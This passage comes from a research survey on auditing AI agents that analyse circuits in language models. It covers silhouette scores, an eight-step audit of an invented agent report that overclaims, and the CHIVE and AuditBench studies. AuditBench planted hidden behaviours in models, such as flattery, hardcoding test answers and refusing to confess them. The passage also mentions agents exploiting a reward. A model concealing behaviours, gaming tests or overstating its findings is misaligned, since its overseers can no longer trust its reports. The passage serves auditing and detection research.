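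They then scored each grouping with the *silhouette score*. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and let $b$ be its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.67. If the agent had put it in the wrong group, so that $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, it would score −0.67. A score near 0 means that the head is about as close to another group as to its own.

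| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Agent, best | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
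| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, and on average neither beat the human groups. Neither system was consistently better than the other. The one-shot system's lead on Entity Tracking was about twice the variation between runs, but on the other tasks the differences were about as large as that variation or smaller. On Entity Tracking, even their best grouping scored well below the human one. The human description of the value fetchers fits some of those heads poorly, but the heads may still belong together.

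The human scores are also low. The highest is 0.21, and the Colored Objects groups score almost 0. We can't tell from the score alone whether those groups fail to reflect real similarities between the heads or exchanging weights is a poor way to detect such similarities.

Haklay and colleagues also checked whether groupings with higher silhouette scores agreed better with the human groups. On the GPT-2 indirect-object task, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.74. Ignoring ties, the grouping with the higher silhouette score agreed better with the human groups in about 87% of pairs. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.51 on three other tasks, and 0.03, or about chance, on the Pythia task. A researcher could therefore use silhouette scores to choose among several runs of an agent, but they wouldn't help with every circuit.

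A more basic limitation is that the measure scores only the groupings. If an agent correctly grouped the three name movers but described them as heads that suppress the repeated name, its silhouette score would be the same as with a correct description. The measure also covers only attention heads, and it can't be applied to the Greater-Than circuit, where all the heads are in one group and there is no second group for comparison.

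Both small and large distances can be misleading. Swapping the weights of two heads that hardly affect the output will barely change the predictions, so the heads will look alike even if they do different things. Two heads that do the same job may look different if their layers are far apart, because each has learned to read what the residual stream contains at its own layer. This is a concern for Entity Tracking, where the value fetchers span 16 layers.

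### Predicting new experiments

Researchers can score the descriptions without an answer key by testing whether a description helps someone predict the result of an experiment that the agent hasn't run. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did this for explanations of unexpected behaviour in language models. Their agents found such behaviour and edited the prompts to see what changed it. Other agents then tried to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that read only the transcript.

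Their experiments changed prompts rather than components, but the same idea would work for circuits. For head 9.9, one could patch in the head's output from a sentence with the same structure but different names. The logit of the new name should rise if the head copies names, as in the human analysis, and hardly change if the head carries only position, as the agent reported. This experiment could show that the agent's report was wrong, whereas a judge that matches descriptions to human labels would probably accept it.

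## Auditing an agent's circuit

A reader who wants to rely on an agent's circuit can check for most of these problems directly. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, since reading the report and logs may be enough to decide whether to trust the circuit without loading the model.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. State the exact quantity claimed | Wording stronger than the measurement |
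| 2. Find the intervention in the logs | Experiments that never ran, or ran on different data |
| 3. Rerun it with new code | Bugs and lucky samples |
| 4. Change the baseline | Effects of the inserted value |
| 5. Compare with random components | Effects that any equally large set would have |
| 6. Measure direct and total effects | Backups, cancellation and wrongly assigned roles |
| 7. Test new prompts | Findings that hold only for the original prompts |
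| 8. Predict an unseen intervention | Explanations that fit only the old results |

### An invented report on three heads

The report, model and numbers in this example are invented. A model with 144 attention heads completes "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is" with "Wednesday". Each prompt has a counterfactual that names another day, such as "If today is Friday, tomorrow is". The logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual's answer (here "Wednesday" and "Saturday") averages 4.0. An agent writes:

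> Heads P, Q and R are the circuit for naming the next day. P carries today's name to the end of the sentence, and Q and R write the next day's name. The model cannot do the task without them. Ablating them on 200 prompts cut the logit difference from 4.0 to 0.2. The same circuit handles months.

**Step 1.** The auditor splits the agent's conclusion into separate claims and restates each as a measurement. "Cannot do the task without them" becomes the much narrower claim that "setting the three outputs to zero lowers the average logit difference to 0.2 on these prompts". The auditor also notes whether the circuit consists of whole heads or particular connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored the same circuits both ways. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the chosen connections.

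Lin and Liu want authors to do this work themselves. Under their protocol, authors state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

**Step 2.** In the logs, the agent zero-ablated the three heads, together and separately, but on 40 prompts instead of 200. It never intervened on a prompt about months, and it inferred P's role from P's attention pattern. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that makes such log searches easier by linking an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them.

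Checking only the written report can't replace this step. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare a toy account of the indirect-object circuit with a ten-item checklist. The account passed eight items, failing only those on repeated random seeds and on ties during pruning. A convincing description of an ablation that was never run could also pass such a check.

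**Step 3.** The auditor writes new code for the ablation, because rerunning the agent's script would repeat any bug in it. On all 200 prompts, the logit difference falls to 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. The agent's figure of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.22, so the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. If the agent had also searched for the circuit, the auditor would repeat the search on resampled prompts, as Méloux and colleagues recommend.

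**Step 4.** The auditor repeats the ablations with other baselines. The table gives the fall in the logit difference.

| Heads changed | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Q | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| P and Q | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| P, Q and R | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Ablating R matters only when its output is set to zero. R probably writes nearly the same output on every prompt, which later layers need even though it carries little information about the day. With all three heads set to their mean outputs, the logit difference is still 1.5, so the model favours the right day by about 4.5 to 1 and can evidently do part of the task without them.

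Using one ablation baseline for every audit would be a mistake, because the more reliable baseline can differ between circuits. Geng and colleagues compared published circuits with edited versions. For the Greater-Than circuit, zero ablation misranked pairs far more often than mean ablation. For the indirect-object circuit, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

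**Step 5.** The auditor draws 100 random sets of three heads and replaces their outputs with the mean. The logit difference falls by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. *CircuitKIT* expresses such a comparison as a z-score:

$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{\sigma_{\text{rand}}} = \frac{2.5 - 0.15}{0.2} \approx 11.8$$

For a fairer control, the auditor draws random sets of heads from the same layers as P, Q and R, since some layers matter more than others. The average fall for these sets is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which lowers the z-score to 4.2. The auditor then keeps P and Q but swaps R for a random head. The average fall is still 2.5, so R contributes no more than a random head would.

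This control is especially useful for agents that search for a high score. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits by reinforcement learning, uses it to detect circuits that merely exploit the reward. Passing the control doesn't show that a circuit is unique, though. Repeated searches in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for the same computation, and several such circuits could all beat random ones.

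**Step 6.** The auditor measures each head's direct effect by replacing its output with the mean while holding later components fixed.

| Head | Fall in logit difference, total | Fall in logit difference, direct |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Q | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Q writes the answer to the output, and when Q is removed, later components make up 0.4 of the loss. P affects the output only through later components. Patching only the route from P to Q lowers the logit difference by 1.7, so nearly all of P's effect passes through Q. R doesn't write the next day's name.

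**Step 7.** On new weekday prompts ("The day after Tuesday is"), ablating P and Q lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 1.5. On prompts about months, the same ablation lowers it only from 4.2 to 3.9, so the model must rely mostly on other components to name the next month.

**Step 8.** Q might write the answer to whatever the prompt asks, or it might always promote the day after the one mentioned, as the agent's description implies. To test this, the auditor takes Q's output from "If today is Friday, yesterday was" and patches it into "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is". "Thursday" should rise under the first hypothesis and "Saturday" under the second. The auditor records the "Saturday" prediction before running the patch. "Saturday" rises by 2.3 and "Thursday" by 0.1.

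| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| P carries today's name to the end | Kept, for weekdays |
| Q writes the next day's name | Kept |
| R also writes it | Rejected |
| The model can't do the task without the three heads | Rejected |
| The same circuit handles months | Rejected |

A corrected report would state that, on weekday prompts, P passes the day's name to Q, which promotes the following day. Replacing both outputs with their means only lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.6, so other components also contribute.

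The rejected claim about R was an agent error because the agent could have tried another baseline. A careful person could have made the same mistake with a tool that offered only zero ablation. The rejected claim about months was an overstatement, since the agent had no evidence about months.

### Formal tests of circuits

The random control is an informal version of a statistical test. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into three strict tests:

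- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each score higher about half the time. With the tolerance of 0.1 that they used, the circuit should beat the model on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- *Independence*: after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: every connection should matter. To judge this, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how much removing a connection from one of those paths changed the score. A real connection should matter more than most of these.

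They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them built from Tracr programs, including the fraction-of-"x" program.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

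The two circuits that failed every test, indirect-object and Greater-Than, are also the only two from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or about 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes either test unless the data show a violation, so a bad circuit might pass if the test uses too few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

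They also propose two tests that are more lenient, which compare the circuit with 100 random ones. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. By the binomial distribution, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show this at the 5% significance level. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits beat even random circuits that contain 90% of the model's connections.

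A circuit passes the *partial necessity* test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could be drawn from anywhere in the model.

For the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits, patching the circuit with counterfactual values did more damage than patching the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality. An auditor should be careful about failing an agent's circuit on the strict tests, because two of the best-known circuits found by humans also fail them, although both are far better than random.

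### CHIVE, a test by prediction

Prediction is the step that most directly tests an explanation. The prompt-editing study by Karvonen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tried it on a large scale with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
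2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described the function randomNum(max, min) and claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names had evidently misled the model, because the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

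The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. Filtering out vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma. The false claims were hard to dismiss, because the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing.

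A second agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes activations in words. The scores are AUROCs, which measure how well the agent rated true claims above false ones.

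| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering. Allowing between 2 and 10 tool calls made almost no difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings, also without success.

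### Tools, agents or task?

A large part of the problem is that the tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. The NLA output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the NLA's output for every token raised this to just 1.2%, so the agents hadn't simply looked in the wrong places. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by only 0.001.

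Sometimes the tools misled the agent. In one case, Gemma had chosen the Twitch channel "xqc" for a request that named no channel, copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. From the transcript alone, the agent had leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would matter. But the NLA described famous streamers, so the agent concluded that it wouldn't.

The agents were also at fault, because they could have ignored unhelpful output. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to treat a lack of clues as evidence that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The tool alone is an even less likely explanation for Gemini's large losses, since GPT-5.5 had the same tool and lost almost nothing.

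The task also limits what we can conclude. The causes could all be edited in the prompt, which favours an agent that reads the transcript. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, one of the researchers says the result lowered his confidence in these tools. He still expects interpretability to be more useful where behavioural tests are hard to build, such as when checking whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

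The result is therefore mainly a reason not to use these reading tools, with current agents, as evidence of what caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. The result doesn't count against patching or steering, which the study excluded because changing the model's internals could come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Someone auditing a circuit can be less strict and forbid only the interventions whose results they have kept secret.

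CHIVE also trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the results of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which hurt strong ones. Training models to predict the results directly worked better, and brought them within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. A different model trained on the same data did just as well, so there was no sign that the models drew on special knowledge of themselves.

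### AuditBench and planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether an agent can discover a hidden behaviour without a list of hypotheses. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

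With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and they raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of them looked inside the target model. The results for the five tools that did use its internals depended on how the researchers had trained it:

| Behaviour taught through | Training against confession | Average change with internal tools |
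|---|---|---|
| Documents about the behaviour | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | Roughly none |
| Documents about the behaviour | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

The positive result may partly reflect how the behaviours were planted. Narrow training often leaves concepts in a model's activations that are unrelated to the current prompt, and these stand out. In CHIVE's natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt. This could explain why similar tools helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours but not in CHIVE.

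AuditBench also gives clearer evidence of agents failing to use good information. When a target model had learned to hardcode the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Another tool steered models towards honesty, which made them report faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Steering is an intervention, so the agent misinterpreted a causal experiment. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better with the same output.

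### Who should audit?

People, other models and planted answers can all serve as a check on an agent.

| Check | Cost | Independence from the agent | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hours for each report | High, if they haven't seen the agent's conclusion | Standard methods and the published literature |
| Another model | Often a few dollars | Lower, especially within one model family | Training data and habits of reasoning |
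| Planted answers | High to build, low to reuse | High, because the builders know the answer | Whatever planted models lack, such as backup heads |

Human judgement is less reliable than it seems. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right. In the larger audit by Lin and Liu, two people judged whether abstracts disclosed their assumptions. Their agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

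Models are much cheaper. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90, including $0.75 for five separate verdicts from the judge. But the five verdicts aren't independent, because they come from the same model. Critic agents and MechEvalAgent also lack independence when they run on the model whose work they review, and even models from different companies were trained on many of the same papers.

Planted answers are better for testing the auditors than for checking reports about natural models, because they can't establish whether such a report is right. A team could plant errors in sound reports, for example by deleting an ablation from the logs or swapping in a random head, and count how many each auditor finds. The team should also include untouched reports, because an auditor that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

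### A blind comparison with people

To find out whether agents analyse circuits as well as people, researchers would need a circuit that nobody has published. Haklay and colleagues showed how much a model can recall or guess about published ones. A fair comparison could run as follows:

1. **Choose the circuit and check for guessing.** An organizing team picks several new behaviours in a naturally trained model. Before giving the agent any data, it asks the agent's model to describe each circuit from memory and keeps the answer for comparison.
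2. **Seal the test.** The organizers run about 100 interventions per circuit and keep the results secret. The set should include pairs of components, new prompts and several baselines.
3. **Give everyone the same resources.** Several human teams and several separate runs of the agent get the same components, prompts, tools and computing budget. They can run any experiment except the sealed ones, and the organizers log everything, including failures. Working time needs a separate record, since equal hours would mean very different amounts of work.
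4. **Hide the authors.** Everyone fills in the same form, with each claim, its evidence and a level of confidence. An editor evens out the style without changing the content. Judges then guess who wrote each report, which shows whether the blinding worked.
5. **Score the predictions.** Fresh readers use one report each to predict the sealed results. Other readers get only a description of the task, and a third group gets the model's guess from memory. A report is useful to the extent that its readers do better than these two groups.
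6. **Audit the claims.** Auditors who don't know the authors apply the eight steps to every report, because a report can lead to good predictions and still overclaim.

Using several teams and runs matters because people disagree with one another. If two human teams differ as much as a team and an agent do, the disagreement isn't evidence against the agent. The human account is also never the answer key, so an agent can outscore the people by being right where they are wrong.

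One circuit would be too few. If readers correctly predict about 70% of 100 sealed results, a difference of less than about 13 points between two reports could be chance, assuming the predictions are independent. Using the same interventions for both reports should narrow that margin somewhat, but related interventions would widen it. The organizers also need new circuits for each round because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Later models may also learn the results in training once they are public.
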